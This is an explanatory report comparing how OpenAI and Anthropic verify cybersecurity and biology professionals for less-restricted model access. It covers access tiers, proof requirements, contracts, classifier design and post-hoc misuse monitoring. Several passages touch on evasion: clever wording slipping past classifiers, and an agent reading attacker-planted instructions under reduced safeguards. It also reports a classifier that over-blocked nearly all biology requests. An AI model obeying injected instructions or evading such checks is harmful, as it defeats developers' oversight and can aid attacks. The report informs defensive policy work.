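A hardware key does even less against a user who wants to share access. NIST says that its authentication levels protect against theft, not against people who give their credentials away, and that few technical controls can detect or prevent this. A member who wants to sell access could mail the key to the buyer, register a second key and mail that, or keep the key and run the buyer's requests themselves. The hardware does make selling less convenient, because a seller can't email the private number to a hundred buyers. Beyond that, OpenAI relies on its rules, which forbid members to share or sell access,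 and on whatever it notices in the account's activity.

Software that sends requests automatically can't touch a physical security key, so companies protect its access differently. A traditional API key works for anyone who copies it until it expires or somebody cancels it. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a replacement in which the customer's program presents a signed token from the customer's own identity system, and Anthropic returns another token that expires within minutes. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access. NIST's guidelines do not explicitly cover this kind of access.

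### The request

The engineer now has the right permission to send her request. On OpenAI's API, she also has to ask to use that permission in the request itself.

Along with the prompt, a program calling the API can send a setting called access_programs.cyber, which determines the level of cybersecurity access OpenAI's servers apply. Its values include "standard", "daybreak_blue" for defensive work and "daybreak_red" for the higher tier, which covers attack testing and is open only to organisations. On earlier models, a request that left the setting out got the highest level available to the customer. On GPT‑6.1 Terra, such a request gets standard safeguards, even if the customer has the Red approval that Terra requires. In Codex, a switch serves the same purpose and is off by default.

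Anyone can type "daybreak_red" into the setting, just as anyone can claim in a chat to be a penetration tester, but OpenAI's servers check the setting against their own records. The organisation must have approval that covers the model, its owner must have enabled that level for the project, and the API key must belong to the project. If any of these conditions is not met, the request may fail or get standard safeguards, regardless of what the prompt says.

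A user can't create the permission by writing something in a prompt, because the servers check for it in the account's record. If the engineer pasted her approval email into the conversation, that record would stay the same. Clever wording may still get a request past a classifier or persuade a model to answer, but this evades the safeguards without changing which ones apply.

The permission also covers text that the engineer did not write. If she asks an AI agent to examine a suspicious file in which an attacker has hidden instructions, the agent reads them with the reduced safeguards of her account. The servers have verified which account sent the request, but not who wrote every part of it or whether she is allowed to test the system it concerns.

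### What approval leaves in place

Anthropic describes the main effect of approval as access to "reduced blocking classifiers". The classifier would have blocked the engineer's request to confirm a flaw if it came from an ordinary account, but should allow it under Defense Access. The model's own training is separate from the classifier, and OpenAI warns approved customers that its models may still decline a request the system has let through. OpenAI also offers specialised cybersecurity models to customers with Red approval, so the check can change which model answers them as well as what the classifier blocks.

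Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards for approved users, so a penetration tester who asks about biological viruses will meet the same blocks as everyone else. Some cybersecurity work stays off limits at every tier, including extortion, mass destruction of data, and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that approved users may still be blocked by mistake from work that their tier allows.

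The level of access also depends on the model. As of late 2026, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT‑6 Sol but not on the newer GPT‑6.2 Sol or GPT‑6.2 Astra, where customers need Red. A Blue customer who switches to a newer model may therefore have more requests blocked. Even after a customer is approved, OpenAI's system can slow a request that looks risky or send it to a fallback model.

### Why developers keep watching

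When a classifier blocks a request, the developer doesn't need to know whether the user meant harm. Approving a user removes some of those blocks, so the developer has to rely more on finding misuse after the model has answered.

A developer may not be able to tell an approved tester from an intruder by a single request. Over a week, however, the tester might work through one client's systems, while the intruder might move on to the networks of a dozen unrelated companies. The developer can't make this comparison if it deletes every request after answering it.

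Anthropic says it requires data retention from members of the programme so that it can monitor for harmful use and "detect bad actors". Automated systems flag suspicious activity, and by default people must be able to review the flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that sells access to Claude, does not yet support human review, so most of its customers have been unable to join the programme. Stored requests also help with outside complaints, such as a company's report of a break-in, because the developer can search for matching activity and connect it to a verified name.

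Data retention is awkward for security teams because their requests may describe unfixed weaknesses. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their requests and answers. Anthropic lets organisations that already hold an exemption for its most capable models keep this arrangement in the programme, but only for internal work. It also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

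OpenAI's approval for Daybreak neither grants nor cancels zero data retention. For GPT‑6 Cyber, one of its specialised models, OpenAI generally requires projects with zero data retention to set up an additional arrangement called Private Safety Processing. By default, it also accepts API requests for that model only from network addresses the customer has listed in advance, so a stolen API key would not work from a thief's own connection.

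Monitoring shows only what passes through the developer's service. If an employee at an approved company copies a working exploit and sells it, the requests that produced it may look ordinary.

### How access ends

Withdrawing an approved account's access for misuse stops further requests but can't recover an exploit the model has already written.

Access can also lapse without any misuse. A Daybreak member who turns off the required security setting, or removes the last qualifying hardware key, can lose approval. Turning the setting back on doesn't restore access. The member has to verify their identity again and go through another review, which they may not pass. Existing members also lose access if they don't meet new rules by a deadline.

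The developer's own mistakes can also end access. In 2026 OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and asked these users to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access.

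## What must security professionals show to get access?

An independent security professional needs a paid account and a government ID for the entry-level programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic. For penetration testing and exploit development, both companies take applications only from organisations, and Anthropic usually asks for proof from someone other than the applicant, such as an accreditation or an entry in a public registry.

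### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Individuals could pass an automated identity check to have fewer requests blocked, while a limited number of organisations worked with OpenAI to get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The expansion added higher tiers, whose members could use GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cloudflare and CrowdStrike among the organisations that had signed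 up.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August. Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a fix works. Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and similar work, and comes with models trained specially for cybersecurity.

OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 per cent. Blue removes the external safeguards that screen requests, but Sol's training still leads it to refuse such requests. The test doesn't show how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response,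 because it included only the kind of request Red is meant for.

GPT‑5.6‑Cyber refuses less often than Sol and did better at turning known flaws into working exploits. It did worse than Sol in a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to its reports sometimes being shorter and less detailed.

In August, OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations. It has since closed Red to individual applicants, although a few people have it as an exception. The newest models reduce refusals only for organisations with Red approval, so an independent researcher can use them only with the same safeguards as everyone else.

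### Applying to Daybreak

Individual applicants must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. They must set up a hardware security key and OpenAI's stricter sign-in settings before they can start the identity check. Finishing every step does not guarantee approval. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a rejection or give details of the checks behind it.

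Organisations apply by a different route. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must submit it. One approval covers the API and the organisation's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. OpenAI checks the business itself and may also ask about its security capabilities and the defensive work it plans to do. Governments have a separate form.

Approval for Blue does not include Red. If an organisation wants Red, OpenAI tells the account owner to contact their OpenAI representative. The organisation must also enforce single sign-on, which means that staff sign in through their employer's own system. The employer can then end a departing employee's access by closing one account. GPT‑6 Cyber, the newest of the specialised models, requires a further approval on top of Red.

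OpenAI considers factors including identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but it does not say that any particular certificate will be enough. In April it had said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. A passport check fits that description fairly well, but an applicant's value to the wider ecosystem is a matter of judgement, and a small firm may find it hard to predict what OpenAI will decide.

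### What an organisation signs

An organisation that joins OpenAI's programme also accepts a contract, the *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*. A version from before the division into Blue and Red requires the customer to guarantee that its application is "true and correct in all respects" and to report any material change. A customer that gives false information or fails to report a change is in material breach, and OpenAI can end its access without a refund.

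The employee who submits the form makes a weaker promise, confirming that the answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge after proper inquiry and that they have authority to sign for the company. An honest mistake could therefore put the company in breach.

Under the addendum, an approved customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, and only for authorised defensive purposes. The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone else has used its approved accounts or keys.

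The indemnity is probably the most expensive term. If an employee uses the programme to break into someone else's server and the owner sues OpenAI, the employer has to cover OpenAI's damages and legal fees, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. The indemnity covers any use of the approved credentials that violates the addendum, so a company might have to pay even if a thief used a stolen key. Government bodies are exempt where the law forbids them to agree to such a term.

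These promises make lying on an application riskier for a company with something to lose. A bank that lied about its purpose would risk a lawsuit with no cap on its liability. A shell company with no money could make the same promises at almost no risk, which is one reason to check the business as well as collect the signature.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft access to an unreleased model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies … access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers got models with similar abilities. The project began with about 50 participants. In June, Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic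 expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Security teams outside Glasswing could apply to the first Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free program for legitimate dual-use work on the Opus and Sonnet models. It had one level of access and did not include Mythos. In August, Anthropic promised to widen the program in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

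On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) widened the programme and divided it into Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All three tiers include Mythos. Higher tiers allow more kinds of work on the same models, whereas OpenAI's Red tier also gives access to models that Blue customers can't use. Glasswing members move to Specialized Access and don't need new approval for current models.

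Anthropic's requirements are as follows:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, building exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
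| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus proof that depends on the type of applicant | Authority to test such systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Controls the organisation attests | Multi-factor authentication, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication, the same rule on keys, company-domain accounts, devices the organisation controls, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team list, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
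| Approved users | No default limit for organisations; one person for individuals | 75 | 25 |
| Review target | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

Defense Access will suit most applicants, including most operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. These operators need Specialized Access only if their teams carry out high-risk attack tests on those systems. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

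The boundary between Defense Access and Red Team Access may be hard to draw in practice. Defense users are allowed to confirm that a flaw is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, the higher tier, and testers often confirm a flaw by writing a small exploit for it.

Some controls limit the damage if something goes wrong. Outbound network controls restrict which outside addresses a computer can reach, so an AI agent that strays from its task is less likely to attack someone else's system. The rules on sign-in and keys are also becoming stricter. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant authentication too. Organisations that use Red Team or Specialized Access through Anthropic's API must already turn off API keys altogether.

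### What counts as proof of attack testing

Anthropic publishes separate lists of evidence for different kinds of applicant to Red Team Access. An in-house red team first has to show that its employer runs a serious security programme. It can use the cybersecurity section of the employer's latest annual report, a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (which covers how an organisation manages information security) or a SOC 2 Type II report. A bug bounty programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws also counts if it has run for at least 12 months.

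The in-house team also gives its name, its leader and its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. To show that it can do the work, it needs public research, a redacted internal test report, or members with certifications in attack testing. A government red team must provide the same things except proof of a security programme.

An established testing firm needs only one proof, in its own name. Anthropic accepts a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a flaw, or authority to assign CVE numbers. It also accepts full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, or accreditation from a body such as CREST.

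A smaller firm that has none of these must provide everything on a longer list:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in attack testing
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on or use them for other purposes. If an organisation qualifies only for a lower tier, it gets that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Rejected organisations can reapply after seven days.

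### Why a registry counts for more than a profile page

Anthropic tells applicants to send links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or the website of the body that issued a certificate. It says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Although a profile page is outside the conversation, it has the same weakness as a statement in the chat, because the applicant controls both. Applicants can easily write "senior penetration tester" on their profiles whether or not it is true, and a screenshot is just as easy to edit. Verification adds something only if somebody else has checked the claim.

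A tester has to pass the issuer's exam to appear in a certification directory. A researcher generally has to find a flaw that the people responsible for the CVE entry accept as real to receive a CVE credit. A dishonest applicant can't create either record by filling in a form. A certificate issuer also has a reputation to protect, because employers would stop trusting a certificate that anyone could get. As in Spence's model of education, the record is useful because an honest professional usually has it already, while an impostor would have to do a lot of work to get one.

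It also helps to check how long a company has been registered or how far back a bug bounty programme's record goes, because a criminal starting today can't show a year of either. This check deters people in a hurry more than people who plan ahead, who could register a company early or buy an existing one.

Anthropic requires the name on the evidence to match the organisation or person it is verifying, because an impostor could link to a respected firm's genuine accreditation. An applicant's own website is enough evidence for some things, such as which services the firm offers the public, because the firm is the natural source for that information.

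Attack-testing exams measure skill, though, not intentions, and a skilled criminal could pass one.

### Work for clients

Both companies' approval covers only an organisation's own security work. This limit affects testing firms most, because they are paid to test other people's systems.

Every tier covers what Anthropic calls internal use, which is work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug bounty research also counts as internal use if the researcher follows the programme's rules and isn't working for a client. All work for customers is external use, and the organisation needs separate approval for each service or product after it joins.

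The easiest kind of external use to get approved is a managed service, in which the firm's own staff run the model and check the results, and the customer receives only a finished product such as a report. Anthropic also takes applications for "constrained products", in which customers use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output. These are limited to Defense Access, and Anthropic must be able to retain the data. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

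Anthropic said in August that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch has little chance to do that. If an approved firm let its customers write prompts, a criminal could hire the firm and might not need to pass any check. For managed services and constrained products, a company officer must sign off on the application, and Anthropic aims to decide in about a week.

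OpenAI allows a user to test systems that belong to someone else if the user has explicit permission. But it restricts Daybreak to internal work, which it says excludes security services offered to outsiders. A firm that wants to use Daybreak for clients has to join a separate scheme, described in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). Its members include Accenture, IBM, KPMG and specialist firms such as NCC Group and SpecterOps. They can use Blue or Red on behalf of clients, but the clients don't get access to the models.

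### What stays forbidden

Anthropic also prohibits physical-world damage and election interference at every tier. Its list of prohibited work has no stated exception for consent, so a tester hired to check whether a client's website would survive a denial-of-service attack should expect to need another tool.

OpenAI's addendum puts more weight on whether the work is authorised. It forbids cyber abuse, including unauthorised access, credential theft, malware and denial-of-service activity, as well as help for sanctioned organisations or known malicious groups. It exempts authorised testing and research, provided the activity doesn't cause real-world harm, target live systems without permission or give usable help to an abuser. The terms for government customers are stricter in one respect, because they rule out offensive operations even for an approved agency. Contractors may use government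 access only for approved government work, not to protect their own offices.

### The two programmes side by side

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| What an individual shows | Government ID, paid plan, hardware security key | Government ID, paid plan, description of security work |
| Level for attack testing | Daybreak Red, organisations only | Red Team Access, organisations only |
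| How an organisation qualifies for attack testing | Separate eligibility review, single sign-on | Published lists of accepted proof, attested controls |
| Most restricted level | GPT‑6 Cyber, with its own approval | Specialized Access |
| Effect of a higher level | Fewer refusals, and access to more models | More kinds of permitted work on the same models |
| Work for clients | Separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |
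| Time to a decision | Depends on the review | Two days for Defense, two weeks or more for Red Team |
| Storage of requests | Approval leaves the customer's settings unchanged | Required, with exemptions for some organisations |

Anthropic says which documents it accepts, so its applicants can prepare more easily. OpenAI leaves itself more room to decide case by case, which could help an applicant whose record fits none of Anthropic's lists but also makes the result harder to predict.

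In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy that leading AI companies were converging on, and gave Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell other companies' models, but customers who buy through them still need the developer's approval. Anthropic's customers on Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry have to link their cloud accounts to an application that Anthropic reviews, and Amazon's customers need OpenAI's approval to use Daybreak there.

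### Three applicants

Suppose a solo bug bounty hunter, a five-person testing firm and a bank's internal red team all apply to both companies.

The bounty hunter can get Daybreak Blue and Defense Access. Her passport is the most important document for both, since neither company requires a certificate at this level. OpenAI also requires her hardware key. Anthropic asks her to describe her work, and a public bounty profile with accepted reports would support her description. She can then analyse malware and confirm suspected flaws with fewer interruptions. She can't get either company's tier for exploit development, however good her record is.

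She could set up a company, but Anthropic would count a CVE credit only if it were in the company's name, not hers. Without such a credit or one of the other proofs, the company would need two certified testers, and she is only one person. If the company earned a recent credit, it would match one of Anthropic's lists, though Anthropic might still refuse access.

The five-person firm has a better chance. Suppose it registered 18 months ago, has a website describing its services and employs two certified testers. If it also submits a redacted report on a test from last spring, it meets Anthropic's conditions for a smaller firm. If one of the certified testers resigns before it applies, it no longer meets them. A single recent CVE credit in the firm's name would replace all of this evidence.

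The firm must also be able to attest to the security controls, including background checks on its staff. Even then, Red Team Access covers only the firm's own systems. To test a client's network, it must apply separately for approval as a managed service. At OpenAI, the business check and the suitability review determine whether the firm gets Blue or Red, but neither tier covers client work, for which it must join the partner programme. OpenAI invites consultancies to apply, but the list a five-person firm would join includes many very large companies.

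The bank's team has the easiest case in some ways, because it tests its own employer's systems and the bank already has most of the paperwork. The bank can use the cybersecurity section of its annual report to prove to Anthropic that it has a security programme, and a redacted report from one of the team's earlier tests to prove that the team does security testing. The bank must also confirm that someone with authority approves each test. If it applies as a critical infrastructure operator, it must also provide its listing in the sector's registry.

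Anthropic would give the team up to 75 places. On the API, every administrator of the bank's account uses one, so a large bank may have to remove some administrators first. The team might get Specialized Access, but only if it attacks something like the systems that transfer money between banks and can list the authorised tests that Red Team Access would not allow.

For OpenAI, the owner of the bank's account applies, and the bank must pass a business check if OpenAI asks for one. The bank then needs OpenAI's separate approval for Red, which no certificate guarantees. The bank's signature on the contract matters more than other applicants' signatures because a bank has enough money to pay substantial claims under an unlimited indemnity.

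If the bank hires the five-person firm for an annual test, the bank's approval from Anthropic does not cover the firm's testers. The firm has to apply for its own approval.

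## What must biologists show, and what does their institution vouch for?

A biologist who wants fuller help from the most capable AI models usually needs an institution to vouch for her. The bug bounty hunter could get entry-level security access with her own passport, but OpenAI opens its biology programmes only to organisations and university laboratories. Anthropic reserves its most capable biology model for organisations it has vetted. The institution has to show that it exists and does suitable research. OpenAI also requires it to make promises about its staff, and to pay if someone misuses the access and a victim sues.

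### The biology block on Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards relaxed for research and went only to members of Project Glasswing and selected biology researchers, according to HLTH (2026), a health industry outlet. Fable sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, initially Opus 4.8. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers, who learned of the rerouting just as Anthropic was promoting the model for drug discovery.

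Anthropic blocked so much because its tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It concluded that the model could give someone building a biological weapon abilities they "could not find anywhere else". Building a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and nobody could have used the model until then, even for programming.

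Anthropic pictures the classifier as a boundary across a range of requests, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. If the boundary sat exactly where dual-use work begins, any small error would let some of that work through. Anthropic therefore sets it some way into the harmless part of the range, and accepts that the classifier will block requests in this safety margin even though they are very likely benign. At launch, the margin included nearly all of biology.

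To shrink the margin, Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate restricted from permitted content, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still triggered on harmful requests and dual-use research.

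This August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. It moved the blocking boundary through the safety margin but still blocked dual-use research, as Anthropic intended.

Later that month, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted places on its subscription plans. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institute could pass a check and then add the laboratory's researchers. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* warned that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models for their professional work. A virology professor could therefore prove her position to Anthropic and still have Fable block her questions, because the check entitled her only to a free or discounted subscription. Anthropic was building a separate access programme with the US government and had just enrolled its first participants.

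### Why a biologist's purpose is hard to read

The captopril chemists and the vaccine makers both had to start with something dangerous (snake venom or a live pathogen), and only their later work showed their medical purpose. If a scientist asks for help with the first step alone, the request may not show whether the goal is a treatment or a weapon.

Security has a similar problem, but a penetration test has a target whose owner can consent, while a virus has no owner who could give permission to study it. The nearest equivalent is permission from the scientist's institution, which runs the laboratory, usually has a committee to review hazardous experiments, and can stop them. OpenAI's biology terms accordingly limit approved customers to "institutionally authorized" research.

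But an institution's permission is weaker protection than a system owner's consent. A bank that lets testers attack its servers will suffer most of the damage if the test goes wrong, so it has good reason to be careful. A university that approves an experiment with a contagious virus risks its reputation and its staff, but if the virus escapes, most of the people harmed will be people who had no say in the decision.

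Some institutions may be the danger. Anthropic cites a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could give its scientists a genuine laboratory and job titles, and an officer willing to sign any form. Qualified scientists at ordinary institutions can also cause concern. Anthropic reported five such cases of worrying research with Claude in September, which Gounder (2026) discusses in *Anthropic report*.

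### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program in beta in September 2026. Anthropic says the program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. According to Chinese press coverage of the launch, Anthropic grants standard use to a team for a year at a time and high-risk use to a single project for six months.

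Granting access for one project comes closer to establishing authorisation than granting it to a team. Like a penetration tester's statement of work, the approval covers a described task and has an end date. It no longer fits if a project on a vaccine candidate turns into a study of how the virus spreads, and after six months the team has to justify its access again. This could be awkward for honest scientists, whose projects often change direction. Anthropic also still has to check whether requests match the project, because a scientist with high-risk access could ask about something else.

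The programme matters mostly for the Mythos models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two September models were again the same model with different safeguards, and that customers could get Mythos 5.1 only through a trusted-access programme. The same is true of the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 74.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of how well AI agents carry out scientific research. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But an average can hide a large effect on a few people. If only a handful of the tasks involve restricted biology, a block that stops a toxicologist's work altogether would barely change Fable's score.

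Another of Anthropic's tests gives a model 24 hours to design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target and may be useful as drugs. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent, and the cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards removed. For this kind of work, a laboratory might gain more from having safeguards removed than from switching to the strongest model.

By default, anyone who uses a Mythos model has to let Anthropic keep their requests and answers for 30 days for safety monitoring. A drug company may dislike this, because its requests could describe molecules it hasn't patented yet. Anthropic is planning customer-controlled storage, which would ease this concern because the automated monitoring would run on data in the customer's own systems.

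### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI has several routes for biologists, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the others.

| Route | Who can apply | What approval gives |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Use of OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate biology work |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
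| GPT‑Rosalind Discovery | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | A specialised model for everyday science, with stricter monitoring |
| GPT‑Rosalind Research | The same organisations, if they qualify for the higher tier | Specialised models for frontier biology |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at US universities | Free places for the laboratory, without API access |

For the first route, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. Their research purpose must also fit the institution's mission. For example, a children's hospital that wants help with vaccines easily meets this condition. OpenAI may ask for more documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

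The special access programme is less public. Institutions have to ask their OpenAI account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers their biosafety controls, security controls and planned work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Approved institutions get fuller answers about dual-use work, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons.

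GPT‑Rosalind is a family of models built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for business customers in the United States, with Amgen and Moderna among the first users. Since September, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access.

OpenAI tested the first version of the model with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, by having it predict what unpublished RNA sequences would do. OpenAI compared its predictions with 57 earlier scores by human experts, and the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts. The result probably overstates the model's ability a little, because a scientist who didn't already know the answers might have trouble identifying the best attempt. It still suggests why OpenAI wants to know who is using the model.

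The Discovery tier is for work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments, and the Research tier is for more advanced biology. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that Discovery, the lower tier, has stricter monitoring. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but the stricter monitoring may make up for learning less about an organisation before approving it.

### Who shows what in a Rosalind application

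An application for GPT‑Rosalind involves several people. A scientist or manager with authority to represent the organisation starts the application, completes the checks on the organisation, and describes the research. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Request access* also required this person to show a government ID and give basic information about the business.

If OpenAI approves the application, an owner or administrator of the organisation's account must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation. The organisation then chooses which of its scientists can select the model. On Enterprise accounts, OpenAI recommends leaving Rosalind off for ordinary members and turning it on through a special role.

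The scientist who runs the experiments may therefore never show OpenAI a document. OpenAI knows the person who applied and the officer who accepted the terms, and relies on the organisation to know everyone else. OpenAI expects organisations to give access only to people with a "defined, approved need" and to remove it promptly when the need ends.

Universities complicate this arrangement because they are large and their laboratories operate independently. OpenAI warns that one laboratory's approval doesn't cover everyone with an email address from the same university. If the university has an Enterprise agreement, a laboratory has to request access through it. Otherwise, the principal investigator, the senior scientist who leads the laboratory, can apply through the Rosalind Academic Plan.

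The Academic Plan lets the principal investigator control who in the laboratory has access. A pharmaceutical company might have one department run the project and another watch for misuse, but in a small academic laboratory, the person with the most to gain from fast results may also be responsible for noticing a student's strange requests. The plan also lacks some of the privacy arrangements that Enterprise customers get, so a laboratory with sensitive data has to check what protection it has.

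Neither GPT‑Rosalind tier lets an organisation offer the model to outsiders through its own product. A scientist without an institution therefore can't get access that way, and has no other obvious way to get it.

### What the institution promises

Ticking a box on a form takes as little effort as typing a sentence in a chat, so it is better evidence only if the institution would suffer for a false answer or the developer can check the answer. The promises in OpenAI's biology addendum, the contract that comes with Trusted Access for Biology Research, differ a good deal in how well they meet either condition.

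| What the institution promises | What OpenAI could check before approval | What OpenAI can only enforce later |
|---|---|---|
| The application is accurate | Names, registration, affiliation, authority to apply | Unstated plans, and changes nobody reports |
| Staff will do only approved work | Whether the stated purpose fits the institution | Whether the actual work matches it |
| Staff can report misconduct | Whether a policy and a reporting channel exist | Whether anyone dares to use them |
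| Controls limit the risk from insiders | Written procedures, audit reports | Whether managers follow the procedures |
| A named person oversees access | Whether the person exists and holds the post | Whether the person pays attention |
| The institution will report problems within 24 hours | Nothing, since no problem has happened yet | Whether it reports them |
| The institution will cover certain claims against OpenAI | Its finances and insurance | Whether it pays |

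The table lists what OpenAI could check. OpenAI reserves the right to ask for documents, but it may not ask every applicant for an audit report.

As in OpenAI's security programme, the institution guarantees that its application is accurate and must report changes. These commitments help enforce the limit on approved work, which covers only the research described in the application. The permitted categories are broad and include vaccine development, genomics, regulatory work and supervised teaching. A laboratory that described a study of enzymes in soil bacteria must tell OpenAI if it starts work on a human virus, even though both are biomedical research. OpenAI may be able to spot such a change in the laboratory's requests while the access is in use.

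Channels for reporting misconduct matter because colleagues can see things that OpenAI can't. A technician may notice that someone is growing an organism that isn't part of any project, even though that person's requests to the model look routine. OpenAI gives anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection as examples. It could confirm in an afternoon that a university has a reporting line, but it would take much longer to find out whether a doctoral student would use it to report her own supervisor.

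Insider-risk controls include regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and separation of duties, which means that no one can both grant a sensitive permission and use it without somebody else noticing. That separation would be difficult in the Academic Plan for a principal investigator who both controls access and uses the model.

The institution also confirms that it has a named lead, who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. This gives OpenAI a contact and makes it harder for the institution to deny responsibility for supervision after an incident. The lead still needs the time and authority to do the job, and a biosafety officer with 40 laboratories to inspect may not have the time.

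The 24-hour rule covers actual or suspected misuse, unauthorised access, and any breach of the terms. Read literally, it counts the 24 hours from the event, so an institution that discovers a stolen password after a week is already late. OpenAI may respond to a report by suspending access without a refund, which gives an institution some reason to decide that an ambiguous case doesn't amount to a suspicion. OpenAI's own monitoring reduces this temptation, because an institution that stays quiet can't be sure OpenAI hasn't already noticed.

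The institution's obligations can grow after it signs. OpenAI can change the terms by posting an update, and the institution accepts the change by continuing to use the programme. OpenAI can also set new conditions for access at its sole discretion.

### What happens when vetting passes to the institution

Under these terms, OpenAI vets the institution, the institution vets the laboratory, and its head vets the student. At each step, the person deciding may know much more than OpenAI could learn from a passport. A supervisor has read the student's notebooks, met her former professors and seen how she behaves when an experiment fails.

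Having institutions vet their own scientists also saves OpenAI a great deal of work. If 500 institutions each have 40 approved scientists, OpenAI can review 500 applications instead of 20,000 people. But the quality of the vetting then varies by institution. If five of the institutions (1 per cent) sign the form without checking anyone, 200 unvetted scientists have access, and OpenAI may not find out which institutions those are until something goes wrong.

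Liability is supposed to make institutions take vouching seriously. The biology addendum contains the same kind of indemnity as OpenAI's security programme, so the institution has to pay even if only one employee is at fault. The contract doesn't require the employee to pay anything, although the institution could dismiss or sue them, and the police might investigate.

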